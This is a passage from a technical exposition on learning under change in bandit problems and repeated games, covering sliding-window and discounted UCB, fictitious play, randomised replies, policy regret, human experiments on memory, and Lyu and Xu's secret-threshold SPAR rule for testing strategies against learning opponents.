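Other methods do better than the sliding-window rule in games with at most one change. Mendelson and Tadmor point to EXP3.S, in which the player chooses at random with probabilities that depend on past rewards. Its regret is at most of order √(KT ln(KT)), which is close to T^(1/2), so the T^(2/3) regret in these games is due to the sliding-window rule and can be avoided. In the harder games of Besbes and colleagues, where many small changes can add up to the same budget, T^(2/3) is the best that any method can achieve, and a sliding window can be optimal.

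The result is also compatible with the √T guarantee of Garivier and Moulines, who hold the gap between the options fixed while the game gets longer. The main term in their bound is proportional to T ln τ / (Δτ), where Δ is the gap and τ is the window length, so the bound gets worse as the gap shrinks. Mendelson and Tadmor choose the gap after they know the window. With the original window of about 2√(T ln T), the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(3/4).

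For two options and a million rounds, the theorem's bound is about 1,500, or 0.0015 per round. The more detailed formulas in the table give about 3,800 for the best window. EXP3.S's guarantee is of order √(KT ln(KT)), which is about 5,400 here before any constant factor, so these numbers do not show that a sliding window does worse in a game of this length. For a game of 1,000 rounds, the theorem's bound is only 12. The theorem does show that if the game becomes 1,000 times longer, the worst-case regret of the best window grows at least about 100-fold, while √T grows about 32-fold.

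The two games are also extreme cases. A player who knows that nothing will change can avoid the problem in the first by using the whole record. The second depends on a run of identical payoffs that leaves all the options exactly tied when the change comes.

### Does tuning explain the failure of discounting?

In theory, windows and discounting perform about equally well, but Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, found a large difference in a simulation with real data. In the first set of tests, the options were nine groups of users of a film-rating site, and the reward was the number of stars in a random rating by a member of the chosen group. In the second, the options were 80 items from a Japanese online fashion shop, and the reward was 1 if a random past customer had clicked on the chosen item. Each game had 100,000 rounds. The two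 best options swapped places with the two worst four times in the games with sudden changes and twice, over 10,000 rounds each time, in the games with gradual change.

The table shows the average regret over three runs. In the last row, the player gave each option the higher of its sliding-window and discounted indices.

| Method | Films, no change | Films, sudden | Films, gradual | Clicks, no change | Clicks, sudden | Clicks, gradual |
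|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, whole record | 4,718 | 5,763 | 5,612 | 2,175 | 2,180 | 2,177 |
| Discounted UCB | 5,289 | 6,377 | 6,126 | 2,183 | 2,189 | 2,185 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 1,525 | 4,299 | 2,473 | 2,157 | 1,772 | 1,970 |
| Higher of the two | 2,105 | 2,511 | 3,187 | 2,183 | 1,991 | 2,120 |

With discounting, regret grew linearly even when the success rates stayed constant. Chen calls this a fundamental failure of learning and explains that the exploration bonus never shrinks to zero, so the player never stops trying inferior options.

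This explanation holds for any fixed discount, but it also holds for a fixed window that all options share, as the 29% in the earlier example shows. The theoretical guarantees avoid the problem because they rely on a longer memory in longer games. A discount that suits 1,000 rounds can be far too strong for 100,000, so the straight line does not contradict the theory.

The comparison was also uneven. Chen used the true number of changes to set the window in proportion to the average time between them, and acknowledges that no real player would have this advantage. Chen does not report the discount and did not search for the best value of either setting. The discounted memory may simply have been much shorter than the window.

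There is also little evidence that discounting did worse than not forgetting. In the film game with no change, the first two rows differ by 571, and the standard deviations across the three runs were 628 and 530. With the click data, almost all the methods did about equally badly. Chen attributes this to the very low click rates, which make the differences between items tiny compared with the chance variation. The bonus could also contribute. If the player spreads 100,000 rounds evenly over 80 options, each option gets about 1,250 tries and a typical bonus is about 0.1. That is large compared with the average loss of about 0.02 clicks per round, so the player would choose almost at random.

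Tuning may not be the whole explanation, because Chen's window differs from the one in the theory. Each option has its own window, which holds its last τ outcomes however long ago they happened, so a neglected option's outcomes never expire. Once every window is full, all the bonuses are equal, and the player chooses the option with the best remembered average. This probably helps explain why the window did so much better than ordinary UCB in the film game with no change, where forgetting should bring no benefit. Mendelson and Tadmor's first game does not apply to such a window, because it relies on the player forgetting the worse options.

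The disadvantage is that the player may stop retrying rejected options. In Chen's games, a sudden change always made the current favourites worse, so the player saw the drop directly. But the former worst options, now the best, still had poor remembered averages, and the player could easily settle for a middling option instead. This may be why combining the two indices did better in the film game with sudden changes (2,511 against 4,299), since the discounted index makes the player keep retrying neglected options. If a rejected option had improved while the favourite stayed the same, a player with full separate windows would have had no reason to retry the rejected one.

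## Estimating an opponent from past play

In matching pennies, the success rate of showing heads is the probability that the opponent shows heads, so the player can estimate it by counting the opponent's moves. The difficulty is that the opponent may also be counting the player's moves.

George W. Brown proposed the classic counting rule, fictitious play, in 1951. The player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats each move's share of the total as its probability, and chooses the best reply. For example, after 12 heads and 8 tails, a player who wins by matching the opponent's coin expects heads with probability 0.6 and shows heads. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, explain that the rule is called "fictitious" because early theorists saw it as a way for players to work out an equilibrium mentally, without playing the game.

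A Bayesian would use these counts if they believed that the opponent draws every move independently from one fixed mix. That belief is false if the opponent is learning. If both players use fictitious play, each keeps changing their choices in response to the other, so neither faces a fixed mix unless they happen to start at a steady state. Fudenberg and Levine still regard a fixed mix as a reasonable first hypothesis. This assumption works best in large populations, where a player meets a new opponent each time and has almost no effect on what later opponents do. It least suits a long game between the same two people.

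### A steady opponent and one who switches

Suppose the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, independently in each round. A player who knew this would always show heads and win 60% of rounds. A player who instead matches the majority of the opponent's last 5 moves shows heads whenever at least three of them were heads, which happens 68.3% of the time. This player wins 60% of those rounds and 40% of the others, or 53.7% overall. If the player uses the last 25 moves, the majority is heads 84.6% of the time and the player wins 56.9% of rounds.

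Suppose the opponent then switches to showing heads 40% of the time. The best reply is now tails, but the windows are still full of moves from before the switch. The table shows the chance of winning the next round.

| Moves seen since the switch | Last 5 moves | Last 25 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 43.1% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 44.4% |
| 5 | 53.7% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| 15 | 53.7% | 51.6% |
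| 20 | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| 25 | 53.7% | 56.9% |

Over the 25 rounds after the switch, a player can expect to win about 13.2 rounds with the short window and about 12.4 with the long one, compared with 15 for a player who knew of the switch. After that, the long window yields about 0.033 more wins per round than the short one, so it needs another 23 rounds to make up the difference. If the opponent keeps switching between 60% and 40%, the long, 25-move window is therefore better when each spell lasts more than about 48 rounds.

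Fictitious play, which counts every move, does much worse after a switch. If the opponent has shown heads 60% of the time for 100 rounds, heads leads by about 20. If the opponent then switches to 40% heads, the lead shrinks by an average of only 0.2 per round, so it takes about another 100 rounds to disappear. For most of that time, the player keeps guessing heads and wins 40% of rounds.

### Giving recent moves more weight

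The simplest remedy is geometric fictitious play. In *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*, Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011) write it as the familiar update with a fixed learning rate α, applied to the estimated probability of each of the opponent's moves. The formula for the optimal learning rate under random drift also applies here, provided the opponent's mix of moves doesn't drift in response to the player's own moves.

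In a two-move game like this one, any α above 0.5 amounts to replying to the opponent's last move, because that move has more than half the weight. Economists call this Cournot play, after Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model of firms that respond to each other's latest output. Cournot play wins only 52% of rounds against the 60% opponent.

Another approach limits the player's memory. In H. Peyton Young's 1993 model of how conventions develop, players remember the M most recent observations, which is a fixed window. Fudenberg and Levine (2013), in *Learning with Recency Bias*, a working paper that they published in 2014 as *Recency, Consistent Learning, and Nash Equilibrium*, use a memory that forgets at random instead:

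1. The player picks k of the M stored observations at random.
2. The player discards each of these with probability p.
3. The player fills every empty place with a copy of the opponent's latest move.

On average, the latest move fills a share pk/M of the memory, and the shares of earlier moves shrink in proportion. This is the geometric update with α = pk/M, plus some chance variation. Fudenberg and Levine prove that for a fixed α, the expected difference between the memory-based estimate and the geometric one goes to zero as the memory grows, whatever moves the opponent makes. For example, a player who stores 1,000 observations and replaces 100 of them each round ends up within about one percentage point of the geometric estimate with α = 0.1.

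A player who stores 25 observations and replaces one at random each round wins 56.9% against the steady opponent, the same as with a 25-move window. But after a switch, it takes about 17 rounds to replace half of the old observations, compared with 13 for the window, and 36% of them remain after 25 rounds.

Smyrnakis and Leslie adjust the forgetting factor, 1 − α, during the game. After each move by another player, the player checks whether forgetting slightly more slowly would have given that move a higher probability. If so, the player starts to forget a little more slowly, and otherwise a little faster. Smyrnakis and Leslie tested the method on problems where several players pursue a common goal, such as assigning vehicles to targets or responding to a disaster. The players settled on a solution about as fast as with other versions of fictitious play, or faster. Because the players were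 cooperating, these tests give little indication of how the method would do against a hostile opponent. The player still has to choose a starting value and a step size, and Smyrnakis and Leslie warn that bad choices can lead to poor results.

Smyrnakis (2018), in *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter*, tracks the opponent's hidden inclination towards each move instead of its probability. The inclinations follow random walks, and a formula converts whatever values they take into probabilities between 0 and 1. Smyrnakis proves that in games with two players and two moves each, players who use this method end up at a pair of moves where neither would gain by changing only their own move, provided such a pair exists.

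### Why no window is safe

All of these rules except the memory that forgets at random pick one move for any given history, so an opponent who knows the rule can calculate the player's next move. In matching pennies, an opponent who wins when the coins differ can then show the other side and win every round.

A player who tries to match the opponent by showing the majority side of the opponent's last 5 moves will never win if the opponent always shows the minority side. This can produce the repeating pattern heads, heads, heads, tails, tails, tails. After three tails, for example, the last five moves are two heads and three tails, so the player shows tails and the opponent shows heads. Always showing heads would have won half the rounds against the same moves. With a window of 25 moves, the pattern is 26 rounds long and the player still never wins. Adjusting the window to the data or restarting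 after a detected change does not help, because the opponent can run the same calculation.

Two players can also keep scoring badly without trying to exploit each other. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which each player chooses A or B, and both get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Both use fictitious play, with starting counts of 1 for A and √2 for B. Each considers B the other's more likely choice, so both choose A. The count for A rises to 2, so each now considers A more likely and both choose B. They keep alternating together and score 0 in every round. Each player's frequencies approach half A and half B. If the players chose independently with those frequencies, they would be in equilibrium and average 0.5 each per round.

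### Randomising the reply

The usual remedy is stochastic fictitious play, in which the player forms the estimate in the same way but chooses a move at random, favouring the better reply. In the logit version, if q is the share of heads in the opponent's recent moves, the player shows heads with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(2q − 1))).

The difference in expected payoff between heads and tails is 2q − 1, and β sets how strongly the player responds to it. When β is 0, the player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. When β is very large, the player almost always chooses the best reply. The table shows how often a player with a 25-move window wins against the steady 60% opponent and against one who always shows the side that appears less often in the window.

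| Player's rule | Against the steady opponent | Against the opponent who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best reply | 56.9% | 0% |
| β = 25 | 56.6% | 26.9% |
| β = 10 | 55.6% | 40.1% |
| β = 3 | 52.7% | 47.0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

A little randomness does little harm against the steady opponent, because the player randomises most when the two replies look almost equally good. At β = 10 the player gives up 1.3 percentage points against the steady opponent and avoids losing every round to the other. An opponent who planned several rounds ahead might do better than the results in the last column.

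A short window is easier to exploit. With 5 moves and β = 10, the player wins only 12% of the time against the opponent who always shows the minority side. The smallest possible majority in 5 moves is 3, or 60%, so the player always strongly favours one reply.

Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, work out how to exploit a player who uses the Hedge algorithm. This player chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(η × total payoff), where the total is what that move would have earned in all past rounds. The opponent knows this rule but can't predict the random draws. For two-player zero-sum games with two moves each, they prove that the opponent's best plan is a repeating cycle, apart from a short stretch at the end.

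In matching pennies the cycle has two rounds, and the opponent alternates between heads and tails. After showing heads, the opponent knows that the player leans slightly towards heads, and so shows tails. With the usual setting, η = √(8 ln 2/T), and T = 1,000 rounds, the player shows heads with a probability of only 0.519 after seeing one more head than tails. Hedge is hard to exploit partly because it responds so slowly. The alternating opponent costs the player about 9 wins, so they still win 49.1% of rounds. Against the steady opponent, the same player wins about 589 rounds, around 8 fewer than with ordinary fictitious play.

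### Doing as well as the best fixed reply

A rule is universally consistent if, whatever the opponent does, it earns in the long run about as much as the best single move would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. Stochastic fictitious play has this property, unlike ordinary fictitious play. In matching pennies, always playing heads or always playing tails would have won at least half the rounds, so a consistent player wins at least about half in the long run.

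Like the older measure of regret, this standard compares the player with one fixed choice, so it is a weak guarantee if the opponent changes. Suppose the opponent shows heads 60% of the time for 500 rounds and 40% for the next 500. A Hedge player wins about 58% of the first 500 rounds, but takes so long to abandon heads that they win only about 43% of the last 500. Their overall result still meets the standard.

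Fudenberg and Levine (2013) therefore weight both the record and the payoffs by recency. Their standard compares the player with the best single move against the weighted record. With α = 0.02, the last 50 rounds have about 64% of the weight, so a player who does badly after a switch can't make up for it with old successes. They prove that a player who combines geometric weights with randomised replies falls short of this standard by at most

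7U(ζ + Bα/ζ),

after an initial period. Here U is the largest possible payoff, ζ measures how much the player randomises (1/β in the logit rule), and B is a constant that depends on the form of the randomisation.

The two terms inside the brackets are the loss from randomising and the loss from forgetting. Randomising less reduces the first but increases the second. The best compromise is ζ = √(Bα), which gives a shortfall of at most 14U√(Bα). Quadrupling the learning rate therefore doubles the bound. A player with a short memory adapts quickly but has to randomise more and has a weaker guarantee. A player with limited memory gets nearly the same guarantee if the memory is large enough, because the estimates are nearly the same.

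With limited memory, play can also settle down completely. A strict Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which anyone who deviates alone does worse, such as everyone driving on the same side of the road. Fudenberg and Levine modify the randomised rule so that if all the observations in a player's memory are identical, and the rule already puts nearly all the probability on one move, the player makes that move with certainty. Once everyone's memory contains only the moves of a strict equilibrium, everyone keeps repeating those moves.

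Play also reaches such a state eventually if the game has an equilibrium that is strict by a large enough margin. As long as someone is still randomising, there is some chance that all the players will make the equilibrium moves together for long enough to fill their memories. Because that chance never falls below a fixed minimum, this will happen at some point in an endless game. With geometric weights, however, old moves never lose all their weight.

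Fudenberg and Levine knew of no earlier rule that was both consistent in this sense and certain to reach a strict equilibrium. But their proof gives no useful indication of how long reaching one takes. If each of a player's 25 memories has a 10% chance of replacement per round, the chance that all of them are replaced in the same round is 10^(−25). Gradual replacement would usually be much faster. The result also does not apply to matching pennies, which has no strict equilibrium because one of the players always wants to change.

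Players may not need a long memory if they can learn from each other. In *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory* (Block, Fudenberg and Levine, 2019), players remember only the last period but see how payoffs are distributed across the whole population. In most games, overall play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

### Opponents who respond to the player

Consistency compares the player with the best fixed reply to the moves the opponent actually made. But if the player had behaved differently, the opponent might have too. For example, always showing heads would have won half the rounds against the recorded moves of an opponent who predicts every move. If the player had actually done this, the opponent would have predicted heads each time and won every round.

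*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show the opposite mistake, in which the usual standard makes a good strategy look bad. Defecting always earns a player more in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate. In the paper's version, two players who always defect get 0.2 each per round, while two who play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, get 0.6 each. But against the record of constant cooperation, always defecting looks even better, so the tit-for-tat player's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Players who minimise this kind of regret end up defecting.

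Liu and colleagues propose repeated policy regret instead. It compares the player's total payoff with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had responded to it in their usual way. By this measure, the regret of two tit-for-tat players does not grow in proportion to the length of the game.

The new measure is harder to minimise. Liu and colleagues prove that if strategies can depend on the history in any way, the regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. For example, an opponent might refuse to cooperate for the rest of the game because of the player's first move, and the player would learn this too late. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that opponents behave similarly after similar histories, so that the effect of an old move fades. They also limit how much the comparison strategy can vary over time. A player can learn by trial how an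 opponent who forgets gradually will react. But each trial also gives the opponent information, so the player has to decide when to stop testing.

Under these limits, Liu and colleagues give three methods, one of which minimises the new regret directly if the opponents change their strategies slowly. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone, minimising the new measures of regret led to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

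### How much past play people use

Cheung and Friedman's *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997) estimated how much individual players in laboratory games discounted past moves. The discount factor γ, equal to 1 − α, is the weight of each move relative to the one after it. A γ of 1 is fictitious play and a γ of 0 is Cournot play. Some players were close to fictitious play, some to Cournot play, and others were in between. A model with a single γ for everyone fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

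The estimates assume that players' beliefs are a weighted average of past moves. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, tested this by asking players what they believed. In their main experiment, 28 students played 60 rounds in fixed pairs. Each player chose green or red, and the game had the following payoffs in points, with player 1's first:

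| | Player 2: green | Player 2: red |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Player 1: red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Both colours have the same expected payoff for a player who believes the opponent has a 40% chance of choosing green. Above 40%, player 1 should choose green and player 2 should choose red. Before each round, the students wrote down the probability that their opponent would choose each colour and earned up to 10 cents for accuracy.

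The students' stated beliefs swung widely from round to round, while the averages used in fictitious play soon settled down. The two differed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1. Students chose the best reply to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time. Their choices matched the best reply under fictitious play or Cournot play only about 55% of the time, and random choices would do so 50% of the time.

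One possible explanation, according to Nyarko and Schotter, is that the students chose first and then stated beliefs to justify the choice. They rule out that the students were using fictitious play and inventing beliefs to fit it, because many choices were best replies to the stated beliefs but not to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Asking for beliefs did not seem to draw the students' attention to them either, since leaving out the question in a second experiment did not change the conclusions.

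The same students could also appear to have a long memory or almost none, depending on how γ was estimated. When Nyarko and Schotter chose each student's γ to match the stated beliefs, the values clustered around 1, and for 19 of the 28 students they were above 1, which gives old moves more weight than new ones. This is probably because a nearly constant average runs through the middle of the swings in stated beliefs and a single γ can't do much better, not because people remember the distant past best. When they estimated γ from choices instead, many students had values near 0, and half had values below 0, which make no sense as a measure of memory.

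The stated beliefs were also poor predictions. The students earned an average of $4.26 for them, and would have earned $4.43 by reporting past frequencies. Under the payment rule, someone who wrote 50% in every round would have earned $4.50. The opponents in this game seem to have been too unpredictable for either past frequencies or stated beliefs to help much. Stated beliefs were slightly more useful for choosing moves, since a student who always chose the best reply to them would have earned 4.19 points per round, compared with 4.15 for the best reply to past frequencies.

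A short memory is harder to justify when the environment doesn't change. In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich had people bid for an object from a computerised seller for 30 rounds. The object's value to the seller was random between 0 and 10, and the seller accepted any bid at or above it. The object was worth a fixed amount k more to the buyer. The best bid is k, because a higher bid mostly adds purchases that lose money.

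In the first experiment, with 190 people, the average bid over the last ten rounds was 6.02 when k was 6, almost exactly right. When k was 3, it was 5.15, and people earned only about 10% of the best possible expected payoff. Always bidding 5 would have earned about 56%, so much of the loss came from changing bids from round to round. A strong focus on the latest round explains both averages. A buyer who assumes the next value will equal the last one bids about 5 on average, or 5.5 with whole numbers. That is a good bid when k is 6 but a bad one when k is 3.

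In the second experiment, with 75 people, buyers saw the seller's value even after a rejected bid. They raised their next bid after a very high value and lowered it after a very low one, but there was no detectable effect two or three rounds later. A statistical comparison of models with different memory lengths selected the one that used a single past round.

In the third experiment, 273 people played with k at 3. Those who faced one seller per round bid an average of 5.02 over the last ten rounds. A second group made one bid to ten sellers at once and saw all ten results, but they did no better, with an average bid of 5.22. A third group also faced ten sellers but saw only their average profit and the average value of the objects they bought. Their average bid was lower, at 4.02, and they earned significantly more than the other two groups. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because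 the second group had all ten results in front of them. The difficulty seems to be in combining the results, so keeping a running count of an opponent's moves may help a player more than trying to remember more rounds.

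## When testing a strategy teaches the opponent

Often a player can only find out whether a strategy works by using it, and the opponent may learn a defence from the same games. In the stone-taking game of Lyu and Xu, the player leaves a pile of four stones and wins only if the opponent misses the winning reply. Suppose the chance of a miss starts at 80% and falls by 1% of its current value each time the position comes up. After 30 games the player has won about 69% of them on average, but the chance of winning the next game is only 59%.

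The player could estimate a decline this smooth and correct for it, but an opponent may also find the winning reply suddenly, right after the last game the player has seen.

### Practise, then use the strategy once or abstain

Lyu and Xu turn this into a decision problem. The player tries a strategy in practice games that carry no reward and decides after each one whether to stop. After stopping, the player either uses the strategy in one more game or abstains. The relevant success rate is the one after the opponent has adjusted to the last practice game.

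The player sets a target q for the success rate and an error tolerance ε. In the examples here the target is 0.6 and the tolerance is 5%. A good rule meets two requirements:

- **Validity.** The player uses a strategy whose rate has fallen below the target with probability at most ε, whatever the opponent does.
- **Success.** Suppose the rate starts at least Δ above the target (the margin) and falls by at most λ per game. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the player chooses the strategy within N practice games and while its rate still meets the target.

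A player who always abstains satisfies the first requirement but never the second.

### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose again that one opponent keeps the rate at 70% and another lowers it to 50% right after game n. The first n games look the same against both, so the player is equally likely against either to stop testing after game n and start using the strategy. This is a mistake against the second opponent, so its probability can be at most 5%, and the same limit applies against the steady opponent.

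This holds for every n, so to use the strategy with a total probability of 95% against the steady opponent, the player must spread the decision over at least 19 possible stopping times. Playing one more game gives some evidence about a drop after game n, but it also gives the opponent another chance to adjust.

The stopping time has to depend on something random that the opponent cannot see, and not only on the results. Suppose the player stops after winning 70 of the last 100 games. The opponent sees the same results, so one possible opponent keeps the rate at 0.7 until exactly that moment and then lowers it. Lyu and Xu prove that if the stopping time depends only on the outcomes, a valid player uses the strategy at most 5% of the time, even against an opponent who never changes. Tossing a coin after stopping to decide whether to use the strategy does not help, because the coin could then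 come up in favour of using it at most 5% of the time.

The idea of secret timing is older. Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, describes a frog that wants to cross a road once and knows very little about the pattern of traffic. By choosing the moment at random, the frog can be about as safe as if cars came independently with a small fixed probability. *A Theory of Selective Prediction* (2019) shows that a forecaster who predicts the average of an upcoming stretch of a sequence must randomize both the starting time and the length of the stretch. If either is always the same, some sequence causes an expected squared error of at least 1/64. In both papers the sequence is fixed in advance, whereas the opponent in the stone game reacts to each result.

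### A secret block of games

In the simplest valid rule that Lyu and Xu describe, the player divides the practice games into 40 equal blocks, secretly picks one at random, and plays until the end of that block. The player then uses the strategy if its wins in that block reach a threshold that a strategy with a success rate of exactly 0.6 would reach at most 2.5% of the time.

The player can make a mistake in two ways. First, the rate may fall below the target during the chosen block, with early wins hiding the fall. This can happen in only one of the 40 blocks, so the chance that the player picked that block is at most 2.5%. Second, the rate may have fallen before the block began, and the player gets enough wins by luck. The chance of this is also at most 2.5%, so the total chance of a mistake is at most 5%.

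This rule is slow. If the true rate is 0.7, each block needs about 290 games to confirm it reliably, so the 40 blocks take nearly 12,000 games.

### Evidence against a secret threshold

The main rule in the paper, which Lyu and Xu call SPAR, uses every game as evidence. The player compares a rate of 0.7 with the target of 0.6. A win is 7/6 times as likely at the higher rate, and a loss is 3/4 times as likely. The player tracks an evidence score, which can never exceed a cap, and a running total. For these numbers and a 5% tolerance, the cap is about 0.0429 if the budget is long. The rule then works as follows:

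1. Draw a secret threshold between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Set the evidence score to the cap and the total to zero.
2. Play a practice game. Multiply the evidence score by 7/6 after a win or by 3/4 after a loss.
3. If the score is now above the cap, add the excess to the total and set the score back to the cap.
4. If the total has reached the secret threshold, stop and use the strategy in the next game. Otherwise return to step 2, and abstain if the budget runs out.

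Suppose the first five results are win, win, loss, win, win. The first two wins each add 0.0071 to the total. After the loss, the next two wins bring the score back above the cap and together add only 0.0009. The total is then 0.0152. Because every threshold is equally likely, this is also the probability that a player with these results has already stopped.

The cap keeps the chance of a mistake within 5%. Suppose the rate falls below 0.6 right after some game. That game can add at most 0.0071 to the total, so the chance that it makes the player stop is at most 0.0071. From then on the rate is at most 0.6, so the multiplication in step 2 does not raise the score on average, because 0.6 × 7/6 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1. The total can therefore gain, on average, no more than the score right after that game, which is at most 0.0429. Adding 0.0071 and 0.0429 gives 0.05.

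The opponent cannot work out the threshold from the player's moves, because the player uses the same strategy in every practice game until the end.

Because of this caution, even a perfect record has little effect at first. A player who wins every game is not certain to have stopped until 140 wins, whereas an ordinary likelihood-ratio test of 0.7 against 0.6, with the same 5% tolerance, stops after 20 straight wins.

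### How many games it takes

If the margin Δ is known, Lyu and Xu show that the number of practice games must be at least of the order

q(1 − q) / (εΔ²),

and that SPAR needs no more than this, apart from a constant factor. For a target of 0.6, a margin of 0.1 and a tolerance of 5%, the expression equals 480. If the player knew that the rate was fixed, 1/ε would become ln(1/ε), and the result would be about 72.

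These figures show how the amount of testing grows, but they are not sample sizes. The constants in the proofs put the number of games for this example anywhere from 30 to 31,200, and the lower figure comes from a theorem that covers only margins up to 0.05. By a rough calculation, the version of SPAR above needs about 1,200 games to have a 95% chance of adopting the strategy, if the rate stays at 0.7. An ordinary fixed-length test needs about 240 games to keep both error rates within 5%. Guarding against a learning opponent therefore makes the test about five times as long here.

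The difference between 1/ε and ln(1/ε) comes from the secret threshold. An ordinary test can stop when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio reaches ln(20), or about 3. SPAR is guaranteed to stop only when that logarithm reaches 1 divided by the cap, or about 23. This higher limit applies even if the opponent never adjusts, because the player does not know that.

The margin also has to last long enough. If the rate falls by at most λ per game, the margin lasts for at least Δ/λ games, and this number must be of the same order as the number of practice games. Rearranging gives a limit on the speed of the decline:

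λ ≲ εΔ³ / (q(1 − q)).

For a margin of 0.1, the limit is about 0.0002 per game. Halving the margin divides the limit by eight, because the player needs four times as many games and the margin lasts half as long. If the opponent learns much faster than the limit, no practice budget is large enough, because extra practice only gives the opponent more time to learn.

The stone game at the start of this section is well outside the limit. The success rate starts at 0.8, falls by about 0.008 in the first game, and drops below 0.6 after 29 games. By the formula, a margin of 0.2 requires about 120 games.

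### Choosing among several strategies

A player with several strategies could verify each one, but searching first takes fewer games. In Lyu and Xu's method, the player tries every strategy for 2 games, then 4, then 8 and so on, until one wins often enough. The player then runs SPAR on that strategy alone and starts a new count. Longer trials can reveal smaller margins, so the player doesn't need to know the margin in advance.

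With K strategies, the number of games is on the order of q(1 − q)/Δ² × (K ln(1/ε) + 1/ε), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, this formula gives about 770 games for four strategies, compared with 480 for one. Each strategy adds only about 72 games to the search, because a mistake during the search wastes some time but does not lead to accepting a bad strategy.

Testing one strategy may also weaken another. If both lead to the same position, using either teaches the opponent to defend against both. In the stone game, taking one stone instead of two leaves a pile of five, so the opponent has to learn a different reply and the two strategies wear out separately. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes such links with a graph that shows which options change when the player uses a given one. Lyu and Xu sort strategies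 into groups that share a weakness. A strategy's margin only has to be large enough to withstand its own verification and the trials in its own group.

### Simulated opponents

Lyu and Xu ran 20,000 simulations of each of three settings, with a target of 0.6 and a tolerance of 5%. In the first, the player had four strategies and 96,000 games. Three strategies had a constant success rate of 0.55. The fourth started at 0.80, fell to 0.62 between its 400th and 600th uses, stayed there until its 55,000th, and then fell to 0.59 by its 65,000th. The second setting was almost the same, but the first decline was faster.

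In the third setting, the player had two strategies and 250,000 games. One had a constant success rate of 0.55. The other had a rate of 0.65 until the player had won 100 games with it, 0.62 until the wins reached 100,000, and 0.50 from then on. All four methods in the table used the same search and differed only in how they verified the strategy that passed it.

| Method | First setting: right | First setting: wrong | Average games | Third setting: right | Third setting: wrong | Average games |
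|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 94.5% | 0% | 15,041 | 97.1% | 0% | 143,345 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 79.6% | 0% | 20,522 | 53.3% | 0% | 168,274 |
| Secret block | 29.1% | 0.1% | 51,692 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 174,700 |
| Test using all games | 0.2% | 94.6% | 95,258 | 0% | 0% | 249,519 |

In the remaining runs, the player abstained. The last row shows the danger of a long record. In the first setting, the player used nearly the whole budget, and the tens of thousands of good early games outweighed the later ones. The strategy's success rate was 0.59 by the time the player chose it.

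SPAR did best, but the simulations provide little evidence about whether secrecy is necessary. The likelihood-ratio test has no guarantee against a learning opponent, yet it never chose a bad strategy in these simulations. That is because the declines in a strategy's success rate depended on how often the player had used it or won with it, not on when the player was about to stop.

Its lower success rate is also partly due to tuning. The test was set to detect a rate of 0.65, but the true rate was usually 0.62, where the evidence for 0.65 over 0.60 shrinks on average. SPAR took its comparison rate from the search, which suited the small margin better. The secret block did badly because a block in the first setting has at most 2,400 games, enough to confirm a margin of 0.02 only about half the time.

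### Rock–paper–scissors against a learning program

The other test used opponents from a psychology experiment. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) had 192 students play 300 rounds each against one of eight programs that looked for patterns in their moves. The simplest program counted how often the player repeated their last move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move that loses to it. It used the most frequent of these choices to predict the player's next move, then played the move that beats the predicted one.

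Of the 21 people who faced this program, 17 won more rounds than they lost. The most complex programs kept 27 counts instead of three, and only 8 of the 46 people who faced the two strongest won at least as many rounds as they lost. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) reports the fuller experiment and finds that people could change simple patterns in their own moves but had great difficulty changing more complicated ones.

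Lyu and Xu took the 21 recorded matches against the simplest program and had their procedure choose the moves in place of the person after round 100, while the program went on counting. The procedure's three strategies were the three choices that the program counted, and a draw was a failure.

The success rate follows from the program's rule. Suppose the player has most often switched to the move that beats the last one. After rock, the program expects paper and plays scissors, so a player who repeats rock wins. Repeating has a success rate of 1 until its count catches up with the leading count. The rate then drops to 0.5 while the two are tied, and to 0 once repeating leads.

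With 80 practice rounds and a target of 0.55, the procedure chose a strategy that still met the target in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for the likelihood-ratio test. With 200 rounds, it succeeded in only 1.6% of replays, and the other methods always abstained. The procedure did worse with more rounds because its first trial of each strategy lasted 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the program more time to adapt. It beat the other methods at all eleven targets from 0.50 to 0.60, but at 0.55 it almost always failed to find a usable strategy in time.

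This is roughly what the theory predicts when an advantage disappears quickly. It also shows the disadvantage of knowing nothing about the opponent, since a player who knew the program's rule could find the winning choice from the three counts without practice. The students also had the advantage of scoring points in every round, so they could benefit from a strategy while it worked.

### When lost effectiveness comes back

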